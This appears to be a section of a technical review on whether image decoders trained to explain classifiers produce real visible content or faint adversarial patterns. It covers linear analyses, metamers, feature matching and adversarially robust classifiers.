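The result of such a search depends on its starting point and its target. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a natural image. When they matched late layers, people who sorted the results into 16 categories did little better than chance, although the networks recognised the results as well as they recognised the originals. This held for all ten standard vision models they tested. Some changes to a model's training or architecture made the images easier for people to recognise, but still much harder than natural ones.

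Decoder training is also a search, and the other losses determine which region it explores. Without a pixel loss, nothing keeps the search near natural images, and Vacanti and Van Looveren's autoencoder, trained without one, produced images that resembled noise. A pixel loss keeps the search close to the blurred average of the possible originals, but so many images have the right prediction that some are probably close to that average too.

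### The activations already contain the prediction

Let a be the activations at the decoded layer and h the rest of the classifier, so that f(x) = h(a). The decoder receives a, so the target of the consistency term, h(a), is a fixed function of the decoder's own input. If the decoder works from the layer just before the logits, h is one matrix multiplication and a softmax, which another network can easily imitate. For earlier layers, h is more complicated, but a still fully determines the target.

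The required correction is also a function of the activations a. The decoded image depends only on a, so the classifier's prediction for that image does too, as does the difference between the prediction and the target. A sufficiently flexible decoder can therefore learn how large a correction each input needs.

This no longer holds if the target comes from somewhere else. ClaDec uses the true label, which the activations may not reveal when the classifier is wrong. *Sphere Encoder 2* uses a second network's predictions, which the first network's activations may not fully determine.

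The image itself is much less certain. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the quality of images decoded from AlexNet's 1,000 logits depended little on the five largest logits and much more on the small values for all the other classes. A decoder trained only on pixel error therefore gains little from the logits that decide the label, and its images are not guaranteed to reproduce that label.

Another type of explanation method has a related weakness. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which one network selects the important parts of an input and a second network predicts the label from that selection. When the two networks train together, the selection can encode the prediction. For example, the selector could pick a top-left pixel for every cat and a bottom-right pixel for every dog, and the predictor would learn to read this code. A frozen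 classifier cannot learn a new code, so the decoder has to use patterns the classifier already responds to. Adversarial examples show that ordinary classifiers respond to a great many patterns.

### What a small change costs

Suppose a decoder minimizes expected squared error, so it outputs the average of all the images that fit the activations. Let d be a change to this output, with one number per pixel value. Adding d raises the expected squared error by exactly |d|², the sum of the squared changes. The increase has no term proportional to d, because d moves the output towards some possible originals and away from others, and these effects cancel when the output starts at their average.

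The consistency term, by contrast, changes in proportion to d when d is small. Halving d halves the reduction in this term but cuts the increase in reconstruction loss to a quarter. So as long as the term still has a gradient at that image, a small enough change in the right direction lowers the total loss, however small the term's weight. Because the reconstruction loss is flat at its minimum, the consistency term alone sets the direction of the first step, which is the direction an attacker would compute to push the classifier towards the same prediction.

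### The linear case

For a linear classifier one can calculate the best change in full. Take two classes and let w hold one weight per pixel value, so that a change d to the image moves the difference between the two logits by w·d, the sum of each weight times the change at that value. Suppose the decoded image falls short of the original's logit difference by g. Using the squared logit gap as the consistency term, with weight L, the quantity to minimise is

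|d|² + L(w·d − g)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives

d = L(g − w·d)w

so d must be a multiple of w. Writing d as c·w and solving for c gives c = Lg / (1 + L|w|²), and therefore

d = L g w / (1 + L|w|²)

The values of L and g affect the pattern's strength and sign, but it always lies along the classifier's weights, w. Any component perpendicular to w would add pixel error without changing the logits, so no other change closes the gap with as little pixel error. The KL divergence gives a pattern along the same direction because, with two classes, it also depends on the image only through the logit difference.

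A pattern along w does not have to resemble anything a person would recognize. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25 of the brightness range, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%. They note that a person would not readily connect the pattern of signs with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

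The change per pixel can be very small because the effects of all the pixels add up. Suppose every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05 and g is 5, which is enough to raise a class's probability from 0.08 to 0.92. For large L, the solution approaches d = g w / |w|². With n pixel values, |w|² is 0.0025n, so each value has to change by 5 / (0.05n) = 100/n on a scale from 0 to 1. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so each changes by 0.033, or about 8.3 of the 255 brightness steps. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so each changes by about 0.17 of a step.

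The decoder can change a value by less than one step because its output is not limited to whole steps during training. Saving the image in 8 bits might not remove the pattern. If the unrounded values are spread evenly between whole steps, about one in six would round to the next step in the direction of the pattern, and the total effect on the logits would stay roughly the same.

The weight L does not have to be large. The solution closes a fraction L|w|² / (1 + L|w|²) of the gap. For the smaller image, |w|² is 7.68, so L = 1 closes 88% of it. If the reconstruction loss is a mean over the pixel values instead of a sum, the consistency term counts 3,072 times as much at the same nominal weight λ, so λ = 0.001 closes 96%.

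In the same example, an initial change of a tenth of a brightness step in every value along w adds about 0.0005 to the summed squared error. With L = 1, it lowers the consistency term from 25 to 24.4, a decrease more than a thousand times as large as the added error.

### From the linear case to real networks

The figure for the larger image assumes that the weight per pixel stays at 0.05 as the image grows. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that this is unrealistic, because networks usually start training with weights that shrink as the number of inputs grows, so that the signals in later layers keep a steady size. The paper proves that, with such weights, the typical gradient per pixel before training is proportional to 1/√n for many common architectures. In its experiments with CIFAR-10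 images enlarged to up to 256 by 256 pixels, the same scaling held after training.

The larger image has 49 times as many values as the smaller one, so its weights should be about 0.007, a seventh of the size. The table shows the change needed to close the gap of 5 under each assumption.

| Image | Size of each weight | Change per value, in steps of 255 | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
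| 32 by 32, colour | 0.05 | 8.3 | 0.0011 |
| 224 by 224, colour, constant weights | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.0000004 |
| 224 by 224, colour, shrinking weights | 0.007 | 1.2 | 0.00002 |

A change of 8.3 steps might be visible as faint grain. A change of 1.2 steps would almost certainly go unnoticed, and it adds only about a fifth as much mean squared error as the slight brightening in the retinal example. The pattern is still harder to see in larger images, but the effect is smaller than it would be if the weights stayed constant.

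A real network has no single w. The gradient takes its place, and it differs from image to image and changes as the image changes. Researchers disagree about how far the linear calculation then holds. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the size of the gradient closely predicted how vulnerable their trained networks were, which suggests that the linear part of the response accounts for most of the vulnerability. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a more direct test. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the test counted the pieces between an image and its adversarial version. The path crossed many pieces, and more than paths in random directions did, which contradicts the assumption that the response is linear all the way.

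This objection affects the numbers more than the argument. The first step depends only on the gradient at the starting image, and decoder training takes very many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one. A curved response may make the final pattern stronger or weaker than the formula predicts, and the pattern may not point along the initial gradient, but training can follow the curve.

### Why the decoder does not restore the missing content

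Drawing what was in the original would also close the gap, and it would lower the pixel error. But at the minimum of squared error, the decoder has already drawn everything it can infer from the activations, so the content still missing is uncertain or lost.

In the uncertain case, such as the lesion with ten equally likely positions, the average image shows ten faint smudges, and its expected squared error, summed over the pixels, is about 2.0. The classifier can detect a full-strength lesion drawn at a guessed position more clearly, but the guess is wrong nine times in ten, and the decoded image is then wrong in two places. The expected squared error doubles to about 4.1. So the reconstruction loss penalises even a realistic lesion, and a pattern along the classifier's gradient can change the prediction by the same amount with a smaller total squared pixel difference.

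Other content has disappeared from the activations. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, a 2015 paper, explains that this is partly by design, since images that differ only in irrelevant ways should have the same representation. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) shows several reconstructions from the same deep activations of a classifier. They all produce nearly the same activations, and those from the deepest layers lack so much detail that the network seems to keep only a sketch of each object. For the cat that the classifier mistook for a dog, the activations may preserve the high score for "dog" but not the patch of fur that raised it. A decoder can then reproduce the score, but the activations don't indicate which patch to draw.

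The consistency term is more helpful when a decoder has left out something it could have inferred, such as a small lesion that barely affects the mean squared error. Drawing the lesion in the right place lowers both losses, which may explain part of StylEx's success with retinal images. But an adversarial pattern can lower the consistency term at the same time, and the objective doesn't ensure that the lesion accounts for all of the improvement.

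### One network can produce patterns for many images

An attacker usually computes a separate pattern for each image, but a decoder has to produce all its images with one set of weights. *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) showed that a single network can learn to produce adversarial patterns for many images. Its loss has the same form as a decoder's, combining a squared pixel error with a term that compares the frozen classifier's output with a target. The target is the classifier's original prediction, changed so that a chosen wrong class ranks first. The network takes an image as input instead of activations and returns an altered version in a single pass.

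Baluja and Fischer trained one network for each target digit to alter images of handwritten digits, and tried different weights β on the pixel error. With the simplest architecture, the classifier accepted the target on 69.1% of the altered test images at β = 0.010, 84.1% at 0.005 and 95.9% at 0.001. The altered digits became less faithful to the originals as β fell. At β = 0.005, though, the digit's shape changed little in most of the examples they examined closely.

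In one variation, the network also received the classifier's activations from the layer before the logits, much as a decoder would. The success rate hardly changed for most settings. But among the successful images, the original class stayed in second place more often in all nine comparisons, for instance in 94.5% of cases instead of 91.7%. The activations apparently helped the network control the finer details of the prediction.

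Baluja and Fischer then attacked Inception ResNet v2, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Networks that redrew the whole photograph made the classifier choose the target class for 56.6% to 92.1% of 1,000 test images, depending on the architecture and the target. New high-frequency patterns that carried the adversarial signal replaced much of the original fine detail in these redrawn photographs. Another attacker network, by Hayes and Danezis, reduced a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 6.8% with changes that people could not see, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

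A decoder with a consistency term has an easier task than these networks, because it has to move the classifier towards the original image's prediction, which the content it reconstructs often supports already. The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues, for example, added perturbations that favoured the correct class. The same explanation would fit the sharp fall in ClaDec's classification loss with only a small increase in pixel error.

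Some of Baluja and Fischer's networks added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, and one that targeted "soccer ball" placed part of a recognisable ball in the lower left corner. A decoder could similarly learn to add a standard mark for each class. The mark would be visible, but it would show only what the classifier associates with the class and nothing about the particular image.

The patterns were also largely specific to the classifier used in training. For one set of networks, the success rate on handwritten digits was 82.5% with that classifier and between 7.7% and 28.9% with four others, one of which had the same architecture. Training against three classifiers at once raised the rate to 34.7% and 64.1% on two classifiers not used in training.

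CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of picture, is the closest parallel to a decoder that hides information in a plausible image. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turns a photograph into a map, a second turns the map back into a photograph, and the loss requires the result to match the original. The second network restored details that the map did not visibly contain, such as a pattern of black dots on a roof that the map showed as plain grey, because the first network had hidden them in a faint high-frequency signal. Random noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness steps did nearly the maximum damage to the restored photograph, while smooth, low-frequency noise did little. Unlike a frozen classifier, the second network learned during training,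 and it became steadily more sensitive to the hidden signal. But when Chu and colleagues froze the trained network and searched for inputs directly, they found that a faint pattern on virtually any map could make it produce a photograph of their choice. They warn that any loss that passes one network's output through another may have this problem.

### When the argument fails

If the classifier's prediction for the decoded image is already nearly right, g is close to zero and there is little left to correct. This is likely for simple images that the decoder can rebuild almost perfectly, such as handwritten digits.

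A small weight on the consistency term also limits the pattern. In the linear case with |w|² = 7.68, the decoder closes half of the gap when L is 0.13, and about 7% when L is 0.01. Baluja and Fischer's results follow the same trend, although most attacks still succeeded at their heaviest pixel weight. Lowering L makes the pattern fainter but doesn't turn it into content, because d has the same direction for every L.

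A weak decoder may be unable to draw the pattern. If a decoder can only produce blocks of 4 by 4 pixels in a single colour, and neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the weights largely cancel within each block. The typical change needed for the 32 by 32 image then rises fourfold, from 8.3 to about 33 brightness steps, and the pixel loss rises sixteenfold. Real decoders are seldom so coarse, but few layers, a narrow bottleneck or smooth upsampling would also make the pattern harder to draw.

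Training can also fail for less obvious reasons. When Baluja and Fischer's networks only added a perturbation to the photograph, the two architectures succeeded on 43% to 86% of images for three of the targets, but on only 0.2% and 0.0% for the fourth, "volcano". One of these architectures reached 88.1% for "volcano" when it redrew the whole photograph, so it could produce suitable patterns. All the networks trained only briefly and with the same settings, and the cause of the failure is unclear.

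The size of the change needed also depends on the classifier. If its gradients are half as large, the same gap requires twice the change per pixel and four times the squared error. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that penalising large gradients during training weakened the effect of image size and eventually removed it, though accuracy began to fall at about that point. The gradients may also point towards visible features of a class. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), Augustin, Meinke and Hein changed images to raise a classifier's confidence in a chosen class. High-frequency noise was enough for an ordinary classifier, but classifiers trained to resist such changes tended to become confident only after features of the class had appeared.

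## Does matching activations instead of predictions help?

Matching activations helps somewhat, because far fewer images can reproduce thousands of inner activations than a handful of class probabilities. The benefit depends heavily on the layer. A match at an early layer nearly determines the image, but at the late layers from which explanations are usually decoded, people often can't recognise the images that match. The decoders that produced readable pictures with activation matching also used other losses.

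### What the extra numbers constrain

Write φ(x) for the activations that an image x produces at a chosen layer. The feature-matching penalty is

F = Σⱼ (φⱼ(x̂) − φⱼ(x))²

with one term for each activation j. If two images produce exactly the same activations at one layer of an ordinary feedforward classifier, they also produce the same activations at every later layer, and the same prediction. So any image with F = 0 satisfies the consistency term too, while many images that satisfy the consistency term have a large F.

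An approximate match gives no such guarantee, because F weights all activations equally and the classifier does not. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, and the difference between two logits gives one of them a weight of 10. An error of 0.5 in that activation changes the logit difference by 5 but adds only 0.25 to F. An error of 0.05 in every activation adds 2.5 to F, ten times as much, and may hardly affect the prediction. This may be why the denoiser that Liao and colleagues trained on inner-layer activations recovered slightly less accuracy than the one they trained on logits.

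Depth changes both the number of activations and what they describe. In AlexNet, a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values. The last convolutional layer passes on 9,216 activations, the next two layers have 4,096 each, and the final layer has 1,000 logits. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 activations for an image with 150,528 values, so at least 50,176 directions of change remain free even if every activation imposes an independent constraint. The real number is higher because many of the activations are zero, and a zero only requires the unit's input to stay at or below its threshold.

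It also matters whether the decoder works from the same layer that the loss compares. If it does, the target is the decoder's own input, so the decoder has all the information it needs to match it. If the loss compares an earlier layer, the target includes details that the decoder's input has lost. The uncertainty is then the same as with a pixel loss, except that the decoder averages over activations instead of pixels.

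There is good evidence that activations capture something about how images look to people. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang et al. (2018) collected human judgements of image similarity and found that distances between deep activations predicted these judgements far better than older measures such as pixel error. But they tested a fixed set of images. Training a decoder searches for images that make the distance small, and this search can find images for which the distance and human judgement disagree.

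### Feature matching without a discriminator

Dosovitskiy and Brox revisited their AlexNet decoders in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), using a new loss that combined feature matching, usually at the last convolutional layer, with a discriminator that penalised unrealistic images and a small pixel loss that stabilised training. They then removed parts of the loss for a decoder that reconstructed images from the first fully connected layer. With the pixel loss alone, the images were blurred. Adding feature matching made them sharper in places but "very noisy". Only the full loss, including the discriminator, gave clean images that resembled the originals.

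The 2016 paper attributes the noise to the many unnatural images that share each natural image's activations. Similar high-frequency artefacts appeared in *MEIcoder* nine years later. However, the pixel loss played only a minor part in the 2016 experiment, so the noise there is weak evidence about what would happen with a substantial pixel loss.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also measured how close the decoded images were to the originals, in pixels and in the activations of the decoded layer. They scaled the errors so that 100% is the average distance between two different test images. The table compares their full method with the search from *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, which adjusts each image directly until its activations match the original's and uses only a simple smoothness penalty to keep the image looking natural.

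| AlexNet layer decoded | Direct search: pixel error | Direct search: activation error | Trained decoder: pixel error | Trained decoder: activation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 71% | 19% | 43% | 37% |
| First fully connected layer | 80% | 19% | 55% | 48% |
| Second fully connected layer | 82% | 16% | 61% | 45% |
| Logits | 84% | 9% | 63% | 29% |

The search matched the logits to within 9%, yet its images differed from the originals in pixels almost as much as unrelated photographs would. Pixel error can exaggerate a visible difference (a striped pattern shifted by one stripe has a higher error than plain grey), but here the images from the fully connected layers did not look much like natural ones either. At every layer in the table, the images that matched better were the worse pictures.

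A pixel loss alone has the opposite problem. For the first fully connected layer, it gave a pixel error of 46%, the lowest of the methods trained for the study, but an activation error of 79%. AlexNet's activations for the blurred reconstruction were therefore almost as far from the original's as those for a different photograph would be. This leaves a feature-matching term a lot of activation error to remove, and no one has published a measurement of how much of the reduction came from visible content.

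Dosovitskiy and Brox also replaced the trained AlexNet in the feature loss with one with random weights, and the decoder still preserved the key features of the image. The trained network gave the best pictures, but much of the visual improvement evidently does not depend on comparing features that a classifier has learned to use.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed each decoded image back into AlexNet, decoded the new activations and repeated the cycle. Images from the full method changed noticeably only after four to eight rounds. In an earlier version of the paper, they showed that images from a decoder trained on pixel error drifted quickly from the original. The stability confirms that the full loss preserved the activations better, but not that it did so through visible features, since a faint pattern that survived each round would also keep the images stable.

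### Perception Visualization

The most direct evidence about whether people can learn from such decoders comes from Perception Visualization. Giulivi and colleagues decoded the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 that classified photographs from PASCAL VOC, where one picture can have several labels. Their decoder had no shortcut connections from earlier layers, so everything in its images came from that layer's 100,352 activations or from what the decoder had learned about photographs in general.

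They trained it on three losses: squared pixel error (weight 0.2), structural similarity, which compares brightness and contrast patch by patch (0.4), and feature matching at the decoded layer (0.4). They also tried a discriminator, but it did not help, which they attributed to the activations being so numerous and mostly zero. The final display combines the decoded image with Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of a photograph that mattered most for a given class. Regions that Grad-CAM marks as irrelevant fade to white, and the decoded image shows through in the others.

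Giulivi and colleagues included the activation term to stop the decoder from restoring photographs that the classifier had misread. The term doesn't fully prevent this, because a perfect copy of the photograph has the same activations as the original, so F = 0. It can make a difference only where the decoder can't copy the original and has to fill something in. There, the term is low for anything that produces the same activations, which could be the visible feature that misled the classifier or an adversarial pattern.

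Their examples do show visible features. When the classifier misclassified a neon sign as a television, the decoded image contained a screen-like rectangle. For another misclassified image, the decoder drew a second chair where there was a table.

To test whether such images help, 98 people, mostly graduate students in courses related to machine learning, were shown 30 photographs with explanations and asked what the classifier had predicted. Forty people saw Perception Visualization and 58 saw Grad-CAM alone. Each question offered four classes and "I just can't tell", so random guessing among the classes would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was wrong on 14 of the photographs, but the participants did not know which.

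People who saw the decoded images named the classifier's prediction 35.0% of the time when it was wrong, against 8.3% for people who saw Grad-CAM, but they did worse when it was right, at 75.5% against 95.9%. Over all 30 questions, the two groups averaged nearly the same number of correct answers, about 17.0 and 16.5. Most of the Grad-CAM group presumably named what they saw in the photograph, which works well only when the classifier is right.

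The decoded images very likely carried some visible information about the classifier's mistakes, because confused guessing alone doesn't explain the scores. The drop from 95.9% to 75.5% fits about 29% of the answers becoming random guesses, but that much guessing would have raised the score on wrong predictions from 8.3% to only about 13%. Some of the information may have been only a hint that something was wrong, since a participant who suspected an error could rule out the objects in the photograph and choose among the remaining answers. More people also abandoned the survey with the decoded images, possibly because of their poor quality, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

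The study doesn't show that feature matching causes this benefit, because it doesn't compare decoders trained with and without the activation term. The tuning of the weights is covered only in the supplement. ClaDec's basic version, which used only a reconstruction loss, had already made a misclassified sandal look like a sneaker, so the activations themselves may be enough to reveal such errors.

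Giulivi and colleagues also trained a second decoder on 8,000 photographs from ImageNet instead of PASCAL VOC. Its images were less clear in places, but the features that explained the mistakes, such as the outline of a train or a television, remained. This makes it less likely that the first decoder added them because of regularities in its training set. Since both decoders used the same losses and ResNet-50, they could still share any adversarial pattern that the losses encouraged.

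### Matched images that people can't recognise

Matching a natural image's late-layer activations does not guarantee that people can recognise the result. Model metamers are images that start as random noise and are adjusted until their activations nearly match those of a natural image. In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) reported that people recognised metamers matched at early layers but not those matched at the deepest ones. Feather and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with more networks and stricter controls.

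The 2023 search took 24,000 steps per image. The team kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the natural image and if, on three measures, the two images' activations matched better than those of random pairs of images. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Image shown | How well people recognised it |
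|---|---|
| Natural photograph | 88.8% in an earlier laboratory test, and at least about as high online |
| Metamer of an early layer | Well, since it closely resembled the original |
| Metamer of a middle layer | Less well with increasing depth, at a rate that varied between networks |
| Metamer of the last layers of a standard network | Near chance |

A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2019 paper objected that some metamers' activations correlated at only about 0.9 with the target's. Deeper layers seemed harder to match, so a poor match might explain why people failed to recognise the images. The 2023 results largely resolve this objection, because the correlations were generally close to 1 and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

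Another reviewer asked whether anyone else would recognise an image matched to one person's brain, and doubted that metamers were a fair test of a model of human vision. That doubt matters less for decoders, because a person has to be able to read a decoded image for it to explain anything.

Feather and colleagues also tested four networks trained without class labels, and recognition again approached chance at the final layers. The same happened with the five of their ten standard networks that were trained on larger datasets. These networks are older than current encoders such as DINOv3, but the results give no reason to expect that more data or label-free training alone will make a late-layer match safe.

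Many networks shrink their inner grids without smoothing them first, so a fine pattern can register as a coarse one, an error called aliasing. When the team changed AlexNet's architecture to reduce aliasing, people recognised metamers from its intermediate layers much better, but those from its final layers only a little better. Aliasing may therefore be one way high-frequency patterns have the same effect on a network as visible content, but it can't be the only one.

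### Matching several networks at once

Other networks also usually failed to recognise late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of the vision models tested, other networks largely recognised the same metamers that people did. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences between images beyond those its task requires, and that these differences vary from network to network. If so, an image that has to match the activations of several networks should have fewer ways to look wrong.

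In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) searched for metamers shared by several networks, switching between the networks every ten steps. They confirmed that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but a search that combined four convolutional networks (ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18) produced recognisable metamers from layers at about 80% of the networks' depth.

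The researchers measured recognition mainly with about 25 other networks. These networks assigned the metamers the expected class in 47.7% of cases for early layers, 54.7% for middle layers and 41.9% for late layers. Late-layer rates in most previous experiments had been below 20%. The rates varied widely between networks, and the claim that people can recognise the images is based on the researchers' own inspection. The choice of networks matters as well as their number. Combining four standard vision transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly, produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable.

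A decoder could use the same idea by matching the activations of several classifiers, but this would make the image a worse explanation of the classifier under study. The additional classifiers would pull the image towards content that they respond to, whether or not that classifier used it. In the example of the cat mistaken for a dog, three other networks that correctly classified it as a cat would push the decoder away from drawing dog-like features.

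### How much harder it becomes to hide a pattern

The linear calculation for a single logit gap extends to many activations. Let W be a matrix with one row per activation, holding the weights with which it responds to small changes in the decoded image, and let g now be the list of gaps to close. The best change is

d = L Wᵀ(I + L W Wᵀ)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix. With one activation, this reduces to the earlier formula. With more, d is a mixture of the patterns to which the individual activations respond, and the mixture has to get all of them right together.

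Suppose each gap is as hard to close as the logit gap of 5 in the 224 by 224 example, and the activations respond to unrelated patterns. The squared pixel error then grows in proportion to the number of gaps, so the typical change per pixel value grows with the square root of that number. Closing one gap takes a typical change of about 1.2 brightness steps, closing 100 takes about 12, and closing 1,000 takes about 38, which is easy to see. Visible content has an advantage because one correctly drawn object can close many gaps at once.

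However, real activations overlap in what they respond to, so a hidden pattern can require much smaller pixel changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that alters one photograph so that its inner-layer activations resemble those of a second. The attack limits how far any pixel may change, so the result still looks like the first photograph. When Sabour and colleagues used a visualisation method to turn the altered photograph's activations back into an image, the image looked like the second photograph.

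Even hand-designed image features can be matched using adversarial noise. According to *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, Tatu and colleagues could add such noise to make any two images nearly identical under SIFT, a standard way of describing local edges before deep learning. A decoder trained with feature matching and a pixel loss could therefore, in principle, return a plausible but incomplete picture and produce the missing activations by adding a pattern too faint to see. Nobody has measured how often trained decoders do this.

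Comparing activations at an earlier layer leaves less room for adversarial patterns, but it makes the penalty more like a pixel loss. *MAME* (2025) used people's live responses to measure how far an image could shift along a network's activations before they noticed. It found that changes at the first convolutional layer were the hardest to see. Matching that layer would make the decoder reproduce differences that people barely notice and that the classifier may discard a few layers later. A late layer mostly represents what the classifier kept, which is what an explanation needs, but unrecognisable images also match best there.

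## Does a robust classifier force recognisable content?

A robust classifier makes recognisable content more likely but does not force it. Such a classifier is trained to keep its prediction the same when an image changes slightly, which makes faint patterns much less effective. When researchers adjust one image until a robust classifier's activations match those for another, the result usually resembles the other image, which rarely happens with an ordinary classifier. But a robust classifier can still give clearly different images the same prediction. An image decoded using a robust classifier also explains that classifier, which may rely on different features from the one a researcher wants to understand.

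### Training against the worst small change

The standard way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the worst altered version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its label, δ a change to the pixels and ε the limit on the size of δ. Size is often measured by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it. For each image, an attack takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss and scales δ back whenever its size exceeds ε. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

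In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) used seven attack steps and an ε of 3, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 3, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, moves each value by about two of the 255 brightness steps.

The linear case shows why robust training can make it harder for invisible patterns to change a classifier's output. Closing a logit gap of g takes a change to the image of size at least g/|w|, where w holds the classifier's weights. To increase this minimum, training has to make the classifier respond to different properties of the image, because shrinking all the weights shrinks the gap in proportion.

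Suppose two classes differ in two ways. In one class, a patch of 2,500 pixel values is on average 0.2 brighter. This difference is easy to see and has a size of 10 (0.2 × √2,500), but it varies between images with a standard deviation of 5. That class also has a faint texture that changes each of the 150,528 values by a third of a brightness step. The texture has a size of only 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it is the more reliable sign of the class.

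If the two properties vary independently and follow normal distributions, the most accurate linear classifier weights each by its size divided by its variance. The weights are 10/25 = 0.4 for the patch and 0.5/0.0025 = 200 for the texture. Going from one class's average image to the other's changes the logit difference by 0.4 × 10 + 200 × 0.5 = 104, and the texture contributes 100 of that. A decoder can produce the whole change by adding an invisible texture of size 0.52.

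With ε at 3, an attack can shift the texture by six times the difference between the classes. This makes the texture nearly useless as evidence, so adversarial training puts almost all the weight on the patch. The decoder now needs a change of size 10 to imitate the other class, which adds about 370 times as much squared error. The change also has to be in the right place, so it looks like the patch.

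A real network is trained only to keep its predictions stable under changes of up to ε, and a change of two brightness steps is almost invisible. A decoder could still hide a pattern slightly larger than ε. Experiments are needed to show whether robust classifiers also resist much larger patterns.

### Reconstructing images from robust classifiers

Engstrom and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one photograph, the source, until its activations in the layer before the logits nearly matched those of another, the target. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the adjusted image still looked almost exactly like the source. With a robust ResNet-50, it took on the main visible features of the target. The resemblance also appeared when they started from other images or random noise, and when the target came from a class the network had never seen. The search used no decoder, pixel loss or image prior, so the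 robust classifier alone produced the resemblance.

They then limited how far the search could move from the source. With the ordinary classifier, the search could closely match the target's activations while staying near the source. With the robust classifier, it could do so only when the limit was far larger than the ε used in training, so the effect of adversarial training extends well beyond the small changes it directly covers. Even under tight limits, where the match was poor, some features of the target began to appear.

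This search matched about 2,000 activations, but a consistency term compares only predictions. Even with a robust ResNet-50, Balasubramanian and colleagues could replace the object in a photograph without changing the prediction. Adversarial training keeps small changes to an image from greatly affecting the prediction, but its objective does not penalise large changes that leave the prediction the same. A decoder could therefore produce a clear image of the wrong object and still have a low consistency loss under a robust classifier.

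Engstrom and colleagues also relied on printed examples, without testing viewers. Feather and colleagues (2023) tested viewers and found that adversarial training made late-layer metamers easier to recognise, though they were still much harder to recognise than natural photographs.

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained decoders to reconstruct 64 by 64 pixel images from the 1,000 logits of either a robust or an ordinary ResNet-152. The decoder was based on BigGAN, an image generator, and its only loss came from a discriminator that scored whether an image looked real and whether it fitted the logits. Four people compared the two reconstructions of each of 64 photographs, and chose the robust classifier's version as closer to the original 76.5% of the time. It was also closer by LPIPS,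 a perceptual distance based on deep activations, at 0.3138 against 0.3755.

The better images indicate that robust logits retain more visible information about the photograph. They cannot be due to the robust classifier blocking adversarial patterns, because this training never passed gradients through the classifier. The extra information would also help a decoder with a consistency term, because when an image is missing less content, its prediction is closer to the target and an adversarial pattern has less error to correct. The reconstructions still often lost left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects.

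Teterwak and colleagues also retrained the 2016 method of Dosovitskiy and Brox on the robust classifier. The four viewers preferred the newer decoder's images 87.5% of the time, but the older method scored slightly better on LPIPS, at 0.3092. This is probably because the older method trains on a loss very similar to LPIPS, so its decoder learned to score well on LPIPS without producing images that look better to people.

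Both studies concern reconstruction, but neither trained a decoder with a consistency term computed by a robust classifier. It is unknown how much such a decoder would still rely on adversarial patterns.

### Generating and editing images

Most of the other evidence comes from generating or editing images to reach a chosen class rather than to recover an original. When Augustin and colleagues edited images this way in 2020, they observed high-frequency noise with an ordinary classifier and class features with robust ones.

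In the same experiments, adversarially trained classifiers could be very confident about images unlike their training data, even when the images showed no features of the predicted class. They might also be very confident about a decoder's blurred or unnatural images.

Augustin and colleagues therefore proposed RATIO, which adds a second worst-case term to training. This term trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on unrelated images, even after an attack. They measured how often a classifier was more confident about a real CIFAR-10 test image than about an attacked image of something unrelated. This happened 1.6% of the time for an ordinary classifier, 42.0% after adversarial training with an ε of 0.25, and 84.3% for RATIO with the same ε.

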